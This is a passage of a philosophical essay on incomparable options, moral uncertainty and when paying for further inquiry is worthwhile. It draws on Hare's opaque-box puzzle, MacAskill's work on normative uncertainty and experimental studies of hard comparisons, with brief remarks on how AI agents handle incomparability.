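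| Range of the hospice's advantage | Chance that learning d yields a clear ranking | Least expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly d | 100% | 3.99 |
| d − 1 to d + 1 | 92% | 3.51 |
| d − 5 to d + 5 | 62% | 1.98 |
| d − 10 to d + 10 | 32% | 0.83 |
| d − 20 to d + 20 | 5% | 0.085 |

Incomparability reduces the value of inquiry in the same way as an expected lead for the option she would otherwise choose, because what she learns must favour the other option strongly enough to overcome it. When the range of incomparability is very wide compared with her uncertainty about d, inquiry has almost no value, and the argument's conclusion is nearly right.

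Like the donor with her two charities, the trustee may be wrong about which weights are permissible. If d is 4, the hospice's advantage ranges from −1 to +9. Ruling out the most extreme weights might narrow that range to between +1 and +7, and the hospice would then be better.

In the 38 per cent of cases where d falls between −5 and 5, she learns that the projects really are incomparable. This doesn't improve her choice, but it gives her a reason to stop paying for reports. An adviser can give her this information only if he is free to say that neither project is better. It would help her to ask him how much comfort and scholarship each project offers and which ways of weighing them are reasonable, instead of asking only which project is better.

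A machine may be unable to give her that answer. Wang argues that AI agents built as optimisers cannot recognise incomparability. If an agent combines its objectives into one weighted score, it always ranks one option higher or the two as equal. If it only discards options that are worse in some respect and better in none, it may keep both options even when they are easy to rank. It would keep both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, since each achieves something the other does not.

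His tentative remedy is an agent with several reward models that weigh the objectives differently and must agree before the agent counts one option as better. This is the jury in another form, and a small improvement to one option would often not be enough to make the models agree. But the models have to disagree because they represent different permissible weightings, and more data about those weightings will not settle the matter. If they disagree only because their training data were noisy, the agent is ignorant, and more data might help.

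### Prizes in opaque boxes

Uncertainty about incomparable options can also produce a preference that more information would remove. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, imagines someone with no preference between items A and B, who would still have none if either came with a little extra. Bales, Cohen and Handfield quote his main case in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. A coin toss decides which item goes into the left box and which into the right. Another toss decides which box also gets a dollar, and she sees it go into the right one. She cannot see the items, and may take only one box.

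| | A is in the right box | B is in the right box |
|---|---|---|
| Take the right box | A and $1 | B and $1 |
| Take the left box | B | A |

If she could see inside, she would have no preference, because a dollar is too small to settle the comparison between A and B. Since she cannot, each box is equally likely to hold either item, and the right box also comes with a dollar. She has a reason to take the right box and, it seems, no reason to take the left.

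Hare contrasts two rules for such cases. *Prospectism* considers every consistent way of filling in her missing preferences, and permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one of them. However she ranks A and B, she would prefer each item with a dollar to the same item without it, so the right box always has the higher expected utility and she must take it. The rule resembles E-admissibility, but uses a set of utilities instead of a set of credences.

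*Deferentialism* permits her to take either box. She knows that if she could see inside, she would think it permissible to take the left box, and the rule lets her adopt the attitude of this better-informed self. This kind of deferring does not involve letting another person decide. Hare finds both rules attractive but leans towards prospectism.

Bales and colleagues reject prospectism because it conflicts with a principle they call Competitiveness, under which an agent may choose an option if its outcome is no worse than any alternative's, however the world turns out. The left box meets this condition. They also point out that prospectism is sensitive to exact probabilities. If the right box holds A only when a die lands on six, and B otherwise, prospectism permits taking either box. They find this surprising, since the dollar is still in the right box. But the left box is now much more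 likely to contain A, and someone who may prefer A to B may think this is worth a dollar.

Bader (2017), in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, defends taking the dollar without filling in any preferences. He argues that people should compare lotteries by stochastic dominance even when some of the outcomes are incomparable. One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every possible outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for some outcome it gives a higher chance. In Hare's case:

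| Chance of something at least as good as | Right box | Left box |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 50% |
| A and $1 | 50% | 0% |
| B and $1 | 50% | 0% |

The right box is never worse in this table, so it dominates. The comparison uses only rankings the agent already has, such as A plus $1 over A, and she never has to compare A with B.

If Bader is right, a person can rationally prefer one box while knowing that she doesn't prefer its contents. Francis and Gustafsson accept this, and argue that what a better-informed self would think is often a poor guide. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two identical prizes has a dollar attached. The agent knows that she would prefer one of the prizes if she had seen the toss, but she should be indifferent now. So we need an explanation of why she may adopt her informed self's lack of preference in Hare's case.

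They also explain where the preference comes from. Suppose the items are careers in law and poetry, one better paid and the other more fulfilling. Each box offers the same chance of fulfilment, but the right box offers a dollar more on average. Pay and fulfilment still count even though they don't decide between the careers, and here they balance out except for the extra dollar. Repeating the game supports the same conclusion. Someone who plays 1,000 times and always takes the left box can expect about 500 of each item. If she always takes the right box, she can expect the same mixture and will also have $1,000.

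Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, shows that taking either side has a price. Compare the left box with the right box before anyone adds the dollar. The following principles conflict:

- If two options offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities, the agent should be indifferent between them.
- If an option is sure to turn out better than another, she should prefer it.
- If she prefers one option to a second and is indifferent between the second and a third, she should prefer the first to the third.
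- She need not prefer an option to an alternative if it is sure not to turn out better.

The first three principles require her to prefer the right box once it contains the dollar, but the last permits her not to. Hare and Bader keep the principle about equal probabilities, while Bales and colleagues keep the one about never turning out better.

*Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, also by Doody, makes a stronger case against prospectism. Prospectism sometimes forbids an option that is certain to be no worse than its rival and might be better. The gambles below, which Francis and Gustafsson use, show how this can happen. The three states are equally likely.

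| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A and $1 | B | A |
| Gamble 2 | A | A and $1 | B |
| Gamble 3 | B | A | A and $1 |

If one cent is added to every outcome of Gamble 2, prospectism requires the agent to choose it over Gamble 1, although Gamble 1 is better in State 1 and no worse in the other states. Doody thinks the agent has a compelling reason to take Gamble 1. But without the extra cent, the same reasoning would favour Gamble 1 over Gamble 2, Gamble 2 over Gamble 3, and Gamble 3 over Gamble 1. Francis and Gustafsson conclude that the reasoning is unreliable, since nobody should have cyclic preferences. Doody claims only that choosing Gamble 1 is permissible, and that claim does not by itself produce a cycle. The cycle does, however, weaken the reason he gives for it.

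Some philosophers use puzzles of this kind to argue against incomparability. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) prove that, given plausible background assumptions, incomparability makes two attractive principles conflict. One is that a lottery can be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. The other is that a lottery is better if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) finds a similar conflict between the principle about outcomes and the independence principle of standard decision theory.

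Francis and Gustafsson would give up the principle about outcomes. They imagine a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days' holiday, and a gamble with an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and holidays in proportion to their amounts should prefer the plain job. Yet she need not prefer it to either of the gamble's possible results. This is a convincing counterexample for anyone who already accepts incomparability, so the puzzles do not force the trustee back to the ignorance reading.

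Hare's boxes also show that a true verdict may be of little use. If a friend looks inside and reports only that neither box is better, the agent learns nothing she didn't already know, and she should still take the right box for its extra dollar. If the friend tells her where A and B are, her reason to take the right box no longer settles the choice, and she may take either. If she then happens to take the left box every time she plays, she loses a dollar each time.

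The friend's information becomes useful to her if she first commits to one of the items. Suppose her commitment makes A worth $21 more to her than B. If she takes the right-hand box without knowing where A is, she has an even chance of missing it. If she knows, she can always take A. On average, this gains her $10.50 and costs her 50 cents, because the dollar is in the other box half the time. The information is therefore now worth $10 to her.

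### Asking for a decision

If the projects remain incomparable after the trustee has learned all she can, an adviser can still give her a decision. His choice would be as arbitrary as hers, so she should not pay him for his judgement of which project is better. She might pay him to end a costly delay, but she could end it for less by flipping a coin.

A person can be more useful than a coin when there are many choices to make, because he can stick to his earlier decisions. Bales and colleagues describe an agent who swaps A for B, pays ten cents to exchange B for a slightly better version, swaps that for A, and begins again. Each step is permissible on its own, but she pays ten cents each round and gains nothing. A foundation whose grants alternate between hospices and libraries could waste money in the same way. It could avoid this by letting one person set a policy and following it, even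 if the opposite policy would have been just as reasonable.

Asking someone can also obtain a commitment, if theirs is the commitment that matters. On Chang's account, an adviser cannot commit on the trustee's behalf, because committing means putting oneself behind an option. Suppose an AI assistant is helping someone choose between careers in law and music, and already knows everything about both careers and about her. If the careers are on a par, the assistant cannot learn from her answer which is better. But if she answers by committing to music, she gives herself a new reason to pursue it.

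This kind of asking is still useful after a machine has learned all it can from the evidence, because the machine cannot create a person's commitment by predicting it. This argument depends on Chang's controversial claim that people can create reasons by an act of will. Without that claim, the case for asking would have to rest on human agency, as it does in the Model Spec.

A commitment must also be strong enough to settle the choice. Suppose law's advantage over music ranges from −3 to +7 units across the permissible weightings. A commitment that adds 2 units to music shifts the range to −5 to +5 and, like a sweetening, leaves the careers incomparable. One that adds 8 units makes music better on every weighting. Chang says only that committing *may* give a person most reason to choose an option, which allows for both kinds of commitment.

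Wang doubts that machines can settle hard choices in this way. They can pick an option arbitrarily, but to resolve the choice they would have to modify their own objectives, and he thinks the drawbacks and benefits of letting them do so are unclear. Still, he doesn't conclude that machines should always hand hard choices to people. A car may face many hard choices on one journey, and stopping to ask the driver each time would be dangerous and would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car.

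## Deciding whether to inquire before knowing what kind of case it is

A self-driving car that meets many hard choices on one journey needs a way to decide which ones justify an interruption, and a trustee who pays for every inquiry needs a way to decide which choices justify one. Neither can usually tell in advance whether the options have a ranking that someone could discover. The trustee might find the ignorance reading probable, give some credence to Raz's and Chang's views, and also suspect that "better" is vague in her case.

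She doesn't have to settle that dispute first. Let q be her credence that the hospice and the library have a ranking that the available inquiry could help to reveal. Let V be the value of the inquiry if they do, and c its cost. If they have no such ranking, she pays c and gains nothing. She should therefore inquire if

q × V > c

Suppose the projects are tied in expectation, her uncertainty has a standard deviation of 10 units, and she can buy a report whose correlation with the truth is 0.5. By the earlier formula, V is 1.99 units. If the report costs 1 unit, or £10,000, q must exceed 1/1.99, which is about one half. Better reports and lower prices reduce the credence she needs:

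| Correlation of the report with the truth | Value if there is a ranking to learn | Credence needed at a cost of 0.5 | Credence needed at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 42% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 1.99 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 3.19 | 16% | 31% |
| 1 | 3.99 | 13% | 25% |

Being confident that a ranking exists is not enough to justify paying for the report. Dorr and colleagues' argument might make the trustee 80 per cent sure that one project is better or that the two are equal. If she thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that she could learn about such a ranking if one exists, q is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and she should not pay £10,000 for the report.

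The rule is slightly too strict for some inquiries, because a report on what the projects would achieve can help even if their values are only roughly comparable. In the earlier example, where the permissible weightings shifted the hospice's advantage by up to 5 units either way, a report with a correlation of 0.5 would still be worth at least 0.42 units. If she counts this benefit, q has to exceed only about 37 per cent. An adviser's bare verdict about which project is better would not help if the values are only roughly comparable.

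It can be worth finding out what kind of case this is before buying the report. Suppose q is 0.4, so that she would not buy it. If a check could tell her for certain whether there was a ranking to learn, there would be a 40 per cent chance that she then bought the report, which would gain her about 1 unit after the fee. The check is therefore worth 0.4 units, or £4,000. If q were 0.8, she would buy the report anyway, and the check would be worth only £2,000, because it would have a one in five chance of saving her the fee. The check is worth most when q is close to one half.

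### When a moral view supplies no figure

The rule treats the rest of the trustee's credence, 1 − q, as favouring neither project. MacAskill's *Normative Uncertainty* (2014) explains why she may not be entitled to do that. If she has any credence, however small, in a moral view that has no figure for the hospice relative to the library, her average over all the views has none either. If she gave Raz's position only 1 per cent, she would have no expected choiceworthiness to act on. She would have the same trouble with almost any other choice, because nearly every option might promote one value at the expense of another. MacAskill calls this problem infectious incomparability.

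Jacob Ross had suggested a way out in 2006, when he was writing about nihilism, the view that no option is better than any other and no two are equally good. Nihilism gives a person no reason for or against anything, so Ross argued that she can ignore it and let the rest of her credence decide. The same reasoning would let the trustee ignore Raz. MacAskill objects that it can lead to preferences that go in a circle. He imagines a world leader with three policies. Policy A limits the population and mines some scarce resources, B limits the population and leaves the resources alone, and C limits neither and leaves the resources alone. She divides her credence between three views, each of which can rank only one pair:

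| Moral view | Pair that it ranks | Why it cannot rank the others |
|---|---|---|
| Average wellbeing matters, but only between populations of the same size | A above B | C has a different number of people |
| Average wellbeing and the environment both matter | B above C | A does better on wellbeing and worse on the environment |
| Total wellbeing and equality both matter | C above A | B does worse on total wellbeing and better on equality |

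If she ignores whichever views are silent about a pair, she must prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Another approach, Hare's prospectism, fills in the missing rankings in every possible way and prefers an option only if it is better under all of them. MacAskill shows that this fails too. In his example, Terry is 99 per cent sure of utilitarianism and gives nihilism 1 per cent. He can save a billion happy people or let them die. One way of filling in nihilism's missing rankings makes letting them die better by the value of a trillion lives. Even at 1 per cent, that outweighs the billion lives, so Terry would have no decisive reason to save them.

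MacAskill's solution is for Terry to first ask what it would be rational to do if each view were true, and then combine the answers. If nihilism were true, either option would be permissible. Terry is therefore 99 per cent sure that he should save the billion people and 1 per cent sure that it doesn't matter, so he should save them. This works only for what MacAskill calls permissive accounts of incomparability, on which a person may choose A over B, B over C and C over A on separate occasions. If a person must pick one way of filling in the gaps and keep to it, her arbitrary first pick could still outweigh everything else. The solution also allows such circles across separate choices, which MacAskill had raised as an objection to Ross, but he accepts them to avoid something worse.

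MacAskill and colleagues later took a different approach, distinguishing mild incomparability, where people can sometimes trade one value against another, from radical incomparability, where they never can. For mild cases they return to filling in the gaps. This still leaves some pairs of options unranked after the agent has weighed all her views, which they think is acceptable if it happens only occasionally.

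Radical views can still threaten to affect a choice even when they get very little credence. Suppose someone is 99.99 per cent sure of utilitarianism, and gives the remaining 0.01 per cent to a view on which one person's wellbeing can never be compared with another's. She can save a hundred lives or cure a stranger's headache. The second view doesn't rank these options, so one way of completing it puts the headache a trillion units ahead. MacAskill and colleagues reply that she has no basis for measuring this completed view in utilitarian units. They rescale the two views to have the same variance, a measure of how widely a view's scores are spread across the options. Even the completion most opposed to utilitarianism then favours curing the headache only about as strongly as utilitarianism favours saving the lives, so her far greater credence in utilitarianism makes saving the hundred lives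 the better choice.

On a view without a ranking, the trustee may fund either project and a verdict is worth no more than a coin toss, so she gains nothing by paying the fee. If she first works out what each view permits, as MacAskill's thesis recommends, and then treats the permitted options as equal, she gets exactly the simple rule.

If she fills in the gaps instead, the rule holds only in part. Suppose the missing ranking could put either project up to 5 units ahead. If it puts the hospice 5 units ahead, buying an arbitrary verdict instead of funding the hospice loses 2.5 units on average, plus the fee of 1. If there is a ranking to learn, the report gains her about 1 unit after the fee. Let q be the probability that there is a ranking to learn. Buying the report is better than funding the hospice on every way of filling in the gaps only if q exceeds 3.5 × (1 − q), so q must be above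 about 78 per cent. If q is below 50 per cent, tossing a coin beats buying the report however she fills in the gaps, so she should not buy it. Between those figures, she may either buy the report or fund a project without it.

The simple rule also assumes that the fee, which leaves £10,000 less for the hospice, is equally bad on views with a ranking and views without one. Rescaling by variance does not guarantee this. Christian Tarsney put a similar point to MacAskill and colleagues. One theory might hold that only pleasure has value, and another that pleasure and beauty both have value but can never be compared. Pleasure is surely worth the same on both theories, he suggested, so it seems wrong to treat them as having no common measure. MacAskill and colleagues are not wholly convinced, but they offer a variant of their method that would keep the value of pleasure the same on both. The trustee's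 case supports Tarsney, since someone who thinks that comfort and scholarship are incomparable need not disagree with anyone about what an extra £10,000 would do for dying patients.

### Signs that there is something to learn

The rule is only as good as the trustee's estimate of q, which she can base partly on her own history. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that someone who has done ethical research before should look at how many months she spent on it, how often she changed her view, and how much those changes affected the expected value of her decisions. Someone who has not done such research can use other people's histories.

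Suppose a foundation's grants officer has spent a month on each of twelve hard comparisons. She changed her mind in three, and thinks each change improved her choice by 4 units. Her average gain is 1 unit per month, or £10,000 at the trustee's rate. This average includes the comparisons in which there was nothing to find, so it estimates q × V directly, and she does not need to work out how many of the twelve had a ranking. The average is a good guide only if the next comparison resembles the earlier ones.

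Tarsney objected to this proposal as well, arguing that changes of mind may show that a person is overconfident and overreacts to whatever she has just read, not that she is learning. MacAskill and colleagues concede that people probably overreact to new moral considerations, which would make study look more useful than it is. But they point out that overconfidence can also stop people from changing their minds when they should, as can self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo. They add that studying moral philosophy gives a person more evidence, because she meets more arguments.

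We should treat the objection as a reason to discount the record. If half of the officer's gains were illusory, and those changes of mind did as much harm as good, a month of study is worth £5,000 instead of £10,000, so it would not be worth paying £7,000 for. The reply about people who fail to change their minds does not raise that value. It shows that they could learn more than they do, but the value of the month depends on how much the officer will actually learn.

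A change of mind also may not reflect learning. On Chang's account, a person whose options are on a par may move from design to banking without discovering that banking is better. A record full of such moves would look like a record of learning, so the officer should give more weight to changes that lasted and that she can trace to an argument or fact she had missed. If she tends to change back whenever she returns to a question, another month on it will probably change her answer again without improving it.

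Agreement among informed judges is a second sign that there is a ranking to find. Suppose ten people study the hospice and the library without conferring, and each must name one as better. If there is a ranking and each person has a 70 per cent chance of getting it right, at least eight will agree about 38 per cent of the time. If there is no ranking and each picks at random, this happens about 11 per cent of the time. This much agreement would therefore raise q from 50 to 78 per cent. A more even split would lower it only to about 41 per cent, because good judges often disagree on a difficult question.

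The calculation depends on people picking at random when there is nothing to know. If everyone is fond of hospices, eight out of ten may name the hospice whether or not it is better. MacAskill and colleagues note that philosophers are much more likely than the general public to think it wrong to eat factory-farmed meat. That might be because studying philosophy leads people to the same answer, or because the people who take it up already have something in common. Agreement is better evidence when the judges began with different views, and when they could answer "neither is better".

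The trustee can also imagine larger sweetenings. If no addition to the hospice, however large, would make it better than the library, the two values are probably radically incomparable. If a large enough addition would make it better, the difficulty could come from either ignorance or a more limited incomparability. On the ignorance reading, with a standard deviation of 10 units, adding £100,000 to the hospice would make her 84 per cent sure that it was better, and £200,000 would make her 98 per cent sure. If the projects were incomparable because the permissible weightings differed by up to 5 units either way, adding anything over £50,000 would make the hospice better.

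A more revealing test is whether the sweetening she needs shrinks as she learns. Suppose she studies a source with a correlation of 0.8 with the truth and the projects still look level. Her standard deviation falls from 10 units to 6, so £60,000 would now make her 84 per cent sure. If she already knew what the projects would achieve, and the comparison was hard only because no single way of weighing them was correct, the sweetening she needs would not change. A weak source would not show her much, because at a correlation of 0.5 the sweetening falls only from £100,000 to about £87,000, and few people could notice that change in their own judgements.

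### How people judge hard comparisons

Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, studied what ordinary people think about such cases. They recruited participants online and asked them to imagine choosing between two options. Some compared a successful career as a lawyer with one as an artist. Others had a choice meant to be easy, between careers at two law firms. Participants could answer that the first option was better, worse, or neither better nor worse. Messerli and Reuter then added two days' holiday to one option and asked again. In a second study, participants compared going out with friends and doing sports, or two fitness clubs, and the researchers added a small sum of money instead of holiday.

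| Choice | Participants | Of those who first answered "neither", share who still did after the sweetening |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer or artist | 99 | 78.6% |
| Two law firms | 97 | 9.8% |
| Friends or sports | 105 | 60.0% |

In the fourth group, 77 per cent of those who had answered "neither" preferred the sweetened fitness club.

So people do react differently to the two kinds of choice, as philosophers had assumed. But only 42 of the 99 people who compared careers as a lawyer and an artist thought at first that neither was better. Of those, 33 gave the same answer after extra holiday was added to the legal career, and only 20 of the 33 said that the legal career with extra holiday was better than the same career without it. About one participant in five therefore accepted all the premises of the small-improvement argument.

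Messerli and Reuter say that Regan's position "seems to be refuted" by their results. They consider two ways in which ignorance might explain the answers. First, people might not know how a career would turn out, but they know quite well what an evening with friends is like, and their answers about that followed a similar pattern. Second, people might not know which option they prefer because the two are so close. Messerli and Reuter find it implausible that so many would still be unable to tell which they preferred once one option had been sweetened.

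The second reply does not address the version of the ignorance reading that matters here, on which one option may be much better than the other, so a small sweetening does little to settle which is better. The results are also hard to interpret because none of the three answers let a participant say, as Regan would, that she did not know which option was better. Someone who was unsure would probably have chosen "neither better nor worse". So although the experiment distinguishes hard comparisons from ties, it cannot show whether participants had no preference or did not know what their preference was.

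In a third study, Messerli and Reuter tested larger sweetenings. Of 155 participants, 71 thought a career in law neither better nor worse than one in architecture. Messerli and Reuter asked them how many extra days of holiday, from 0 to 21, would make them choose one of the careers, and how important holidays were to them. The average answer to the first question was about nine days. Messerli and Reuter reasoned that if the careers were strictly incomparable, people would be choosing the holidays and not the career, so those who cared most about holidays should need the fewest days. The two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.07), so they concluded that the careers were roughly comparable.

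This is weak evidence. Respondents could not answer that no amount of holiday would be enough, the answer strict incomparability would lead us to expect. The predicted relation should also hold on the other readings, because someone who values each day more should need fewer days, whether she has to overcome her uncertainty or a range of permissible weightings. The missing correlation is therefore a puzzle on every reading, and may only mean that people are bad at estimating how many days they would need.

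Choices about careers and evenings out also concern what a person wants, not what is morally better. Theisen (2024), in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, asked people directly about moral questions, such as whether a state may limit immigration. In two studies of 182 and 183 people, recruited mostly through German universities, participants said what it would mean for someone to be uncertain about each question and how they themselves would try to reduce such uncertainty.

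In the second study, which used clearer wording, only 12 per cent of answers about moral questions described the uncertainty as being about which answer is objectively correct. Another 38 per cent described it as being about the person's own opinion, 34 per cent as being about the standards of her society, and 17 per cent as a matter of conflicting feelings or attitudes. Yet participants said in only 3 per cent of cases that nothing they did deliberately would reduce it. They most often chose to reflect on their own views (36 per cent) or listen to experts (33 per cent). So most of them behaved as if q were high, while rejecting the kind of moral truth that Regan believes in. Their optimism is poor evidence that they were right, because Theisen had told them to suppose that they wanted to become more certain, and had not chosen the questions for being resistant to sweetening.

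Theisen also worked with Markus Germar to develop a questionnaire that separates uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about values. They tested it on 402 people, who each judged eight scenarios. Adding uncertain facts mainly raised scores for factual uncertainty, and adding a conflict of values mainly raised scores for uncertainty about values. A questionnaire like this could help the trustee decide whether to hire a surveyor or an ethicist. But conflicting values would produce a high score whether or not there was a right weighting for her to discover.

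Compromises are just as hard to interpret. Theisen discusses experiments in which Guzmán and colleagues gave people dilemmas about sacrificing some lives to save others, with options between the two extremes. Many people chose a middle option. Theisen points out that they may have been convinced the compromise was right, or they may have been hedging because they did not know which extreme was right.

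### Paying to wait and leaving it to chance

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) gave people choices involving lotteries and let them pay a small charge to postpone committing themselves. Enough people did so that Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are significantly incomplete.

Paying to postpone rules out simple indifference, because someone who is indifferent gains nothing by waiting. But neither does someone who has no preference and doesn't expect to form one. Only someone who expects to know better later what she wants has a clear reason to pay. She may have a preference she has yet to discover, or she may expect her tastes or circumstances to change. So willingness to pay, by itself, fits ignorance at least as well as it fits the absence of a preference. The trustee would also pay to postpone if she thought q was high.

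Other experiments look at people who leave a choice to chance. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) found that about half of their subjects behaved in line with a model of incomplete preferences. In models of this family, a person considers a set of probabilities and ranks two prospects only when the set gives her enough support, much as in maximality. Cettolin and Riedl ruled out explanations based on distorted probabilities, mistakes, or treating small differences as ties, but not one based on people's ignorance of their own preferences. The prospects also included one with unknown probabilities, so the subjects were closer to a trustee with imprecise credences than to one whose values are incomparable.

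People may also randomise because they are indifferent, or because they like to hedge. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) designed a payment scheme to identify the choices that someone with a complete ranking could make, under a wide range of theories about such rankings. Choices outside that set show that a person cannot rank the options. When subjects' choices departed from standard expected utility theory, even these flexible theories often failed to explain them. Halevy and colleagues conclude that people randomise because they are indifferent, because they like to hedge, and because they cannot rank the options.

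That improves on asking people whether they find a choice hard, because it separates indecision from both indifference and hedging. But a person may be unable to rank two options either because she has no ranking or because she has one and cannot tell what it is, and she could make the same choices in both cases.

To separate these possibilities, an experimenter would have to test people again. She could let undecided subjects learn more about the options, or think about them for longer, and then repeat the offers with sweetenings of several sizes. If they had been ignorant, smaller sweetenings should now be enough to decide them, and those who decided should mostly make the same choice when asked again. If they had no preference to discover, learning more about options they already understood should make little difference. Even then, the experiment could not distinguish someone who had found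 a preference from someone who had formed one in the meantime by committing herself in Chang's sense.
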